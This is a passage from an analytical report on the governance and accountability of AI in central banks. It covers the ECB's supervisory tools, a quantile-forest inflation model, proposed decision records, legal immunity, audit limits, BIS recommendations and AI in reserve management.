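The ECB compares less favourably on suppliers. In February Machado warned banks about relying on a few large technology companies and linked their choice of suppliers to Europe's digital sovereignty. The ECB itself uses two American groups' services for Heimdall, to process files that may contain criminal records and details about candidates' families. It asks banks to manage such dependence rather than avoid it altogether, so its use of these services is not in itself hypocritical. IBM staff who work on Heimdall must be registered with the ECB and sign a confidentiality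 agreement. But the ECB would expect a bank in this position to have a tested plan for leaving its supplier, and the ECB could reasonably tell the public whether it has such a plan itself.

The biggest difference concerns human review. Training and a healthy culture are sensible, but a bank that offered only these as evidence that its staff catch AI errors would probably face more questions. The ECB and national authorities also agreed on non-binding principles for the ethical use of AI in 2025.

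### The case for lighter rules

A supervisor could fairly reply to this comparison that its tools mostly search, translate and summarise. A bank's credit model may score thousands of borrowers a day, many of whom will never speak to anyone, whereas Athena gives a page to a specialist who may have followed the bank for years. The FSB recommends lighter controls for less risky uses, so it would be strange to test a search engine as thoroughly as a lending model. Machado made a similar point, though he added that such uses "are not trivial".

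The ECB's decisions also face scrutiny that a bank's internal decisions do not. The ECB must give reasons for its decisions, and the people concerned can challenge them before the Administrative Board of Review and the EU courts. The chair of the Supervisory Board appears regularly before the European Parliament.

The reply is convincing for tools whose mistakes a supervisor can see, but weaker for omissions. Suppose, hypothetically, that Heimdall misses the decisive passage in only 2% of the questionnaires that contain a real concern, and that staff always rely on its highlights. If about 41% of the 1,672 cases notified in 2025 raised a concern, staff would miss roughly 14 of them a year, and no candidate would complain.

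Parliament has not yet filled this gap either. In 2025, its members sent the chair six written questions about banking supervision. According to the ECB, the answers dealt with bank acquisitions, consumer protection, schemes in which banks support each other, and the digital euro. The chair discussed digitalisation at parliamentary hearings, but a general discussion is unlikely to establish how often Heimdall misses something.

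To test Heimdall, the ECB could run a small trial in several languages, using old questionnaires whose problems specialists have already identified, and compare staff who use the tool with staff who do not. For Athena, it could give supervisors summaries that leave out an important fact and record how many open the source. Publishing the overall results would reveal nothing confidential about any bank or candidate.

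Results like these would also help the ECB decide how much freedom to give its new agents, because the argument that the tools only search and summarise becomes weaker as agents take on more of the work. The FSB suggests listing the actions an agent may not take without human approval, and recording its intermediate steps as well as its final answer. In Katri's case, an agent might compare her board seats with the legal limit and draft a question about them. It could save the draft for an official, along with the pages it had read, but would not be allowed to send the question to the bank.

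## AI analysis in monetary policy and reserve management

Households cannot appeal against an interest rate decision, so members of parliament, auditors and journalists have to question the central bank. They usually ask about the decision, but central banks mostly use AI in the analysis before it.

### From price data to a vote

Staff at a central bank collect and clean data, forecast inflation, work through scenarios and brief the board, which then votes on the interest rate. Using AI at any of these stages before the vote can affect what board members know.

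| Stage | Possible use of AI | Error that could reach the board |
|---|---|---|
| Data cleaning | Flags figures that look wrong | Staff remove a real price jump |
| Forecast | Estimates inflation from many indicators | The model has never seen a similar shock |
| Scenarios | Simulates, for example, a rise in oil prices | Staff leave out a risk the model cannot represent |
| Briefing | Summarises surveys and research | The summary omits the one survey that disagrees |
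| Vote | None | Members debate the figures they have and do not ask what is missing |

Suppose holidays make up 2% of a country's price index and their prices jump by 9% in a month, which adds 0.18 percentage points to inflation. Software flags the jump as a likely error, and an analyst replaces the new price with the previous month's. The forecast comes out at 2.1% instead of about 2.3%, the briefing describes price pressures as mild, and the board cuts the rate. A board member could have questioned the forecasters closely about their model without learning that the holiday price had been replaced.

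*Governance and implementation of artificial intelligence in central banks* (Araujo, Schmidt and colleagues, 2025) reports a late 2024 survey of central banks in 60 jurisdictions, conducted for the Irving Fisher Committee, an international group on central bank statistics. Respondents expected AI to affect monetary policy less than research and statistics. Their answers probably understate AI's effect on interest rates, because boards rely on research and statistics when setting rates.

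### An ECB model of inflation risk

The ECB has published unusually clear information about one of its machine-learning models. *Navigating uncertain times with the help of artificial intelligence* (Arce, Klieber and colleagues, 2026) describes the model, which forecasts euro area inflation and estimates how far the official projection might be wrong. It uses 60 variables, including wages, firms' pricing plans and financial conditions. ECB staff have used it alongside other methods to prepare for monetary policy decisions since the end of 2022, and recently added the same kind of model to their tools for estimating current GDP growth.

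The model is a quantile regression forest, which consists of many decision trees. Each tree sorts past periods with yes-or-no questions, such as whether wages were growing by more than 4%. To make a forecast, the software finds the past periods that land in the same groups as the present one. A period gets more weight if it is a close match in many trees. The estimated chance that inflation will be at or below some level is then:

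chance = total weight of the past periods that were followed by inflation at or below that level

For example, suppose the forest finds ten equally good matches, and inflation afterwards was 1.9%, 2.1%, 2.2%, 2.3%, 2.4%, 2.4%, 2.5%, 2.6%, 2.7% and 2.9%. The average is 2.4%. The ECB's charts show the range between the 16th and 84th percentiles, which here runs from 2.1% to 2.7%. If the official projection were 2.1%, at the bottom of this range, economists would report an "upside risk", meaning inflation could well be higher than projected.

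In the second and fourth quarters of 2025, the model's range for core inflation, which leaves out energy and food, was mostly or entirely above the official projection. Both times, actual core inflation was then 0.2 percentage points higher than projected. The projection was more accurate when it was closer to the middle of the model's range.

These results are encouraging, but four quarters are not much evidence. A range from the 16th to the 84th percentile should contain the outcome 68% of the time, so even a perfectly calibrated model would miss about one quarter in three. Staff also rerun the model several times a quarter but produce the official projection only once, so a later run can use newer data than the projection did. Two of the four economists who wrote the blog post had also co-written the research paper presenting the model.

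A standard random forest forecasts by averaging past outcomes, so it cannot predict inflation higher than any in its training data. This limit matters most in a crisis. The IMF (2026) repeats the saying that policymakers are always best prepared for the previous crisis. A board that consults such a model for a second opinion may get one that also relies too heavily on the past.

### Should accountability start before the vote?

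Elisa Mustacchi (2026), in *When central banks use AI, who is accountable?*, argues that accountability "must move upstream", from the final decision to the analysis behind it. Monetary policy depends on information, she notes, so if AI influences which trends and risks look important, it also influences the board's reasoning, even though the board still formally decides. It may then be clear who voted for a rate rise but very hard to establish who was responsible for the assessment that persuaded them.

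She adds that this matters more because a central bank is independent. Elected politicians cannot overrule the board, so the board owes them a good explanation. It may be unable to give one if part of its reasoning came from a model that nobody can reconstruct.

Central bank boards have always relied on models they could not rebuild. Few board members in 1995 could have reproduced their staff's economic model, but boards still answered for the interest rate. Mustacchi accepts that central banks have always used models and says that AI changes the speed, scale and variety of the information they can process. That is true, but it does not explain why a board member's ignorance of the details should matter more now.

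Traditional models use few indicators and make restrictive assumptions, so economists use their judgement to adjust the results. In footnotes to an ECB blog post, Arce and colleagues suggest that machine learning may reduce the need for this. If an economist raises a forecast by 0.2 points because she expects higher wage settlements, a board member can ask her why. If a machine learning model already accounts for wages, there may be nobody who chose the 0.2 points and can defend the choice.

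Human judgement can also be hard to reconstruct. The economist may not know why she chose 0.2 and not 0.1, and may remember her reasons differently a year later. If the ECB keeps the data and the version of the forest model it used, staff can rerun the model with lower wages and see exactly how the forecast changes. In this respect the model could be easier to examine than the judgement it replaces. A commercial language model is harder to examine because the supplier may have withdrawn the version that summarised the evidence for the board.

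The reply therefore weakens the claim that AI is a wholly new problem, but not the case for better records. If boards have long relied on analysis they could not reconstruct, central banks should also document their older models and their staff's judgements.

### A decision record for one forecast

Mustacchi says that when AI plays a material role in a central bank's analysis, the bank should be able to reconstruct what the system produced, who reviewed it, what limitations they identified, whether anyone questioned or overrode the result, and who took responsibility for using it.

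The ECB ran its model for the first quarter of 2025 on 17 October and 29 November 2024 and on 28 January 2025. A record of the November run could look like this. Everything in it except the date, the type of forecast and the two kinds of indicator is invented.

| Question | Entry |
|---|---|
| What did the system produce? | Core inflation of 2.6%, with a range of 2.4% to 2.8%. The main drivers were wages and firms' pricing plans. Staff stored the data, settings and model version. |
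| Who reviewed it? | Two forecasters who had not built the model. They reran it and got the same result. |
| What limitations did they find? | Wage data from one large country were provisional. With the previous quarter's data, the forecast fell to 2.5%. |
| Did anyone question or override it? | Staff had projected 2.3% before they saw the result. They raised this to 2.5%, not 2.6%, because of the provisional data. One forecaster preferred 2.3% and recorded her reasons. |
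| Who took responsibility? | The head of forecasting approved 2.5%. The chief economist presented it to the board and explained the problem with the wage data. |

Mustacchi's list does not specifically include the projection that staff made before seeing the AI result. It is worth recording, because without it nobody can tell how much the model changed. Here it raised the projection by 0.2 points. Under a simple version of the Taylor rule, a textbook formula for setting interest rates, the central bank raises its rate by 1.5 points for each extra point of inflation:

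1.5 × 0.2 = 0.3 percentage points

This is slightly more than the quarter point by which central banks usually move rates, so a modest revision by a model can be large enough to affect a vote. However, no board follows the formula mechanically, and one quarter's inflation matters less than the outlook for the next few years.

Staff should complete the record before the vote, when nobody knows whether the forecast will be right, and could add the actual inflation figure later. If inflation turned out to be 2.1%, a parliamentary committee could then ask whether the provisional wage data had been wrong and why staff had not waited for better figures.

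A central bank could not do this for every spelling correction or chart, but it could require a record whenever removing the AI output would change the forecast by at least 0.1 points or change a conclusion in the board's briefing. The software's removal of the holiday prices would meet this test, although many people would call it routine data cleaning.

Mustacchi does not ask central banks to publish every output. Immediate publication could move markets or make staff reluctant to write down their doubts. The Federal Reserve already publishes its staff forecasts and rate-meeting transcripts after about five years, and could release AI records with them.

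### Responsibility when a supplier provides the AI

Lawyers at the IMF have argued for several years that using AI does not reduce a central bank's responsibility. Bechara, Bossu and colleagues (2021), in *The Impact of Fintech on Central Bank Governance*, wrote that AI "cannot permit an abdication of responsibility". In their view, a central bank should answer for the analytical tools and data it uses as well as the decision.

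A central bank also remains responsible when it buys the technology. *AI and Central Banks*, by Liu, Gullo and Bechara, compares this with outsourcing by commercial banks, which remain responsible for work they give to another company. A contract can require the supplier to repair a faulty model or pay compensation, but the central bank will probably still have to explain why it chose that supplier. The paper gives the example of the Reserve Bank of New Zealand, which had to deal with a data breach in another company's file-sharing software.

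Liu and colleagues also think that central banks may need to disclose why they selected a system or supplier and how much the system's output influenced their decisions. A central bank can disclose that influence only if someone has recorded it.

### How legal immunity works

This kind of responsibility falls mainly on the institution. Many laws protect the people who work there from lawsuits over their official acts, so that fear of being sued does not stop them from making unpopular decisions.

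*Legal Protection* (Khan, 2018) compared the central bank laws of 143 countries and monetary unions. Only 76 of these laws mentioned liability, and 43 of them excluded it at least in part. The protection covered staff in 36 laws and board members in 31, but the central bank itself in only ten, so a person who cannot sue an economist may still be able to sue the bank.

The protection usually has conditions. Twenty laws referred to good or bad faith, others withdrew protection for negligence or gross negligence, and 33 set no standard. Some laws also provide indemnification, meaning the central bank or the government pays an official's legal costs, though officials may have to pay first. In Kosovo, staff were legally entitled to have their costs covered but had to pay for their own defence until a court cleared them.

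Central Banking's *AI accountability in central banks* reports a warning from three IMF lawyers that officials who rely on AI without meaningful oversight may strain these protections. How much probably depends on the standard in each law. The guide below is rough because courts in different countries interpret these terms differently.

| What the official did | If the law protects good faith | If the law excludes gross negligence |
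|---|---|---|
| Checked the AI forecast carefully but was wrong | Protected | Protected |
| Honestly trusted it and ignored clear warnings | Possibly protected | May lose protection |
| Knew it was faulty and hid this from the board | Not protected | Not protected |

The official in the second row is the difficult case. She was honest, so a law that requires only good faith may protect her, although some courts might treat complete indifference to the warnings as bad faith. A decision record would help or hurt an official's defense depending on whether she had checked the forecast.

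South Korea's law is unusual because members of the rate-setting committee can be personally liable to the central bank for damage they cause intentionally or through negligence. Members who clearly dissented at the meeting are exempt, so a member who doubts an AI forecast has good reason to have the doubt recorded in the minutes.

Even without immunity, lawsuits are unlikely to become the main form of accountability for interest rate decisions. A homeowner who sued would have to show that the forecast was prepared negligently, that it changed the vote and that the vote caused her loss. Each would be hard to prove. A governor who has immunity must still explain the decision to parliament.

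### What the law could require of boards

Liu and colleagues recommend three changes to central bank laws. The body that oversees the central bank's management should have a mandate to oversee AI, including the choice of systems and suppliers. Some members of decision-making bodies should have expertise in information technology, cyber risk, data or AI, with rules against conflicts of interest. Audit or risk committees should have the power to examine the use of AI and a duty to report directly to the oversight body.

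Central bank laws rarely require a board to have a mix of skills. Bechara and colleagues suggest that a law could require at least one member with the necessary knowledge. They also recommend checking whether the law lets the board create a specialised committee or give new tasks to an existing one. Internal rules would cover practical matters such as what staff should do when they find an error in an algorithm.

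Adding one AI expert to a central bank's oversight board may not change much. In many central banks, the board supervises management while a separate committee sets interest rates, so the expert might never see the forecast the committee uses. If the expert does sit on the rate committee, the other members may defer to that person. It would be more useful to give every member a short note on the forecasting model's past errors and to let an audit committee call in specialists.

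### What outside auditors cannot examine

GAO, which examined AI at the US tax authority, could not examine a Federal Reserve inflation forecast in the same way. A 1978 law lets GAO audit the Federal Reserve but excludes deliberations, decisions and actions on monetary policy, along with related staff discussions. GAO can review how the Federal Reserve buys software or protects its computers. It is less clear how far GAO could examine a language model that staff use both to write supervisory memos and to prepare for rate meetings.

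The ECB's statute limits the European Court of Auditors to examining the operational efficiency of the ECB's management. The auditors could probably ask whether the ECB had managed an AI project well and spent its money sensibly. They could not use this remit to decide whether an AI model's forecast justified a rate rise. A private audit firm checks the ECB's accounts, but not its forecasts.

These limits help protect central banks from political pressure. Governments often want lower interest rates before an election, and could use an audit after every unpopular decision to pressure the board. Staff might also stop recording disagreements if they expected auditors to read their emails. But the limits are broader than necessary if they prevent anyone outside from checking whether a central bank tested its model or kept the data.

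### Who could examine an AI-influenced forecast

Several bodies could examine part of the forecast, but each has a significant weakness.

| Body | What it could do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Parliamentary committee | Question the governor in public | Usually lacks the records and technical staff |
| National or EU auditor | Examine spending and management | Cannot review monetary policy itself in the US or at the ECB |
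| Court | Check whether the central bank acted lawfully and gave reasons | Slow, and reluctant to second-guess economic forecasts |
| Internal auditors | Read the full record and rerun the model | Report within the central bank |
| Outside expert invited by the central bank | Examine the methods in detail | Depends on the invitation and its terms |

*Weiss* (2018), an EU Court of Justice ruling on the ECB's bond purchases, illustrates the third row. The court allowed the ECB broad discretion over complex forecasts and technical choices, and checked for manifest errors. An ordinary forecasting mistake would be very unlikely to count as a manifest error.

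The last row may be the most promising. In 2024 Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve, reviewed the Bank of England's forecasting at the request of the Bank's governing body. He found outdated software and significant shortcomings in its main economic model. His review was public and did not require him to decide whether any particular interest rate had been right.

A central bank could arrange a similar review of its AI every few years. The reviewer would choose a sample of decision records, rerun the models and report to a parliamentary committee after a delay. The committee would still hold the bank to account, since it can question the governor and attract public attention. The reviewer would supply the technical knowledge the committee lacks.

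According to Khan, about 20% of central banks in 2009 had formal procedures to follow when they missed a target. The governor of the Bank of England, for instance, must write an open letter to the finance minister if inflation is more than one percentage point away from its target. The letter could state whether an AI model contributed to the forecast and how the model's errors compared with those of other methods.

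### The BIS proposals

The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, published advice on AI from a group of central banks in the Americas. *Governance of AI adoption in central banks* (BIS, 2025) recommends the "three lines of defence", a common way to divide responsibility for risk inside an organisation.

For an inflation model, the first line of defence would be the forecasting team, which tests the model and watches for changes in the data that could make it less accurate. The second would be risk and compliance staff, who set the rules and challenge the team's assessment. The third would be internal auditors, who check whether the first two are doing their jobs. All three lines are inside the central bank, so they can prepare evidence for an outside forum but cannot replace one.

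The BIS also proposes ten actions. The survey by Araujo and colleagues gives some idea of how far central banks had got with them.

| Proposed action | Evidence from the survey |
|---|---|
| 1. Set up an AI committee with members from different fields | 39% had a central structure for governing AI |
| 2. Define principles for responsible use | Boards of directors often oversaw ethical issues |
| 3. Create an AI framework and update existing guidance | 35% had an AI policy, and 33% were writing one |
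| 4. Keep an inventory of AI tools | Some kept inventories of their data and other assets |
| 5. Map the tools and the people they affect | Business departments ran 68% of projects themselves, which could make this harder |
| 6. Assess risks and controls | 75% restricted the use of AI tools |
| 7. Monitor the tools regularly | Some audited AI systems for vulnerabilities |
| 8. Report anomalies and incidents | Some had procedures for responding to incidents |
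| 9. Develop staff skills | A shortage of skills was a leading obstacle |
| 10. Review the framework regularly | Some regularly assessed the accuracy and fairness of AI output |

The survey ended in November 2024 and the BIS report came out in January 2025, so these figures show what central banks were doing before they received the advice. Only 5% had published their AI policy. A member of parliament cannot easily check whether staff followed an unpublished policy. Central coordination of AI was less common in emerging economies (28%) than in advanced ones (52%).

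More recent evidence is thinner but suggests that policies still lag behind use. The SEACEN Centre (2026), which trains central bank staff in Asia, reports continuing shortages of people with AI skills. Central Banking's *Central banks' AI policies must 'catch up' with times* reports that Tobias Adrian, who heads the IMF's work on monetary and capital markets, warned in July 2026 that central banks' AI policies were lagging.

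The BIS report advises central banks to begin with non-critical internal uses and to treat the output of generative AI as a draft for an expert to review. Inflation forecasting is an important use, but the ECB's model is one of several methods, and staff have compared its results with actual inflation for years. A language model that drafts the board's briefing is harder to test, because there is no later published figure to check its summary against.

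### Reserve management

Central banks also manage reserves of foreign currency, bonds and gold, which they may need to support their currency or calm a market. Mistakes in managing these reserves can lose money within minutes, and the loss is much easier to measure than the effect of a poor interest rate decision.

So far, most reserve managers seem not to use AI for investment decisions. OMFIF, a think tank that follows public investors, describes discussions with ten central banks in *Central banks are confronting the AI dilemma* (2025). Most of them used AI only for low-risk work such as scanning news, flagging anomalies and summarising reports. In OMFIF's 2025 survey, 61% of central banks said AI was not yet meaningfully supporting their operations.

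A year later, OMFIF's *Investing amid shifting tides* (2026) found that 89% of central banks in developed economies and 44% in emerging ones reported using AI in some form. "Some form" is a much lower bar than meaningful support, so the figures do not show that use rose sharply. Reserve managers expect moderate change, giving AI's likely effect over the next 12 months an average score of three out of five in Central Banking's *Managers predict moderate AI impact on reserves*.

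The central banks with the most advanced uses of AI were also the most worried. They feared cyberattacks and model errors during unusual events, which are what reserves are meant for. One bank was concerned that many investors' models might react the same way under stress, so that a crisis that once took days could unfold in minutes. Requiring a person to approve every trade would then make it much harder to act in time.

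Even the low-risk uses can affect a trade. Suppose a central bank's news scanner presents an old article about a government's missed payment as new, and a trader responds by selling $400 million of that government's bonds at 1% below their usual price, which costs the bank $4 million. The trader made the decision, but the people who approved the scanner should have to explain why it did not show the article's date. The investment committee could also have limited the loss to at most $1 million by requiring a second person to open the original article before the bank sold more than $100 million in response to a news alert.
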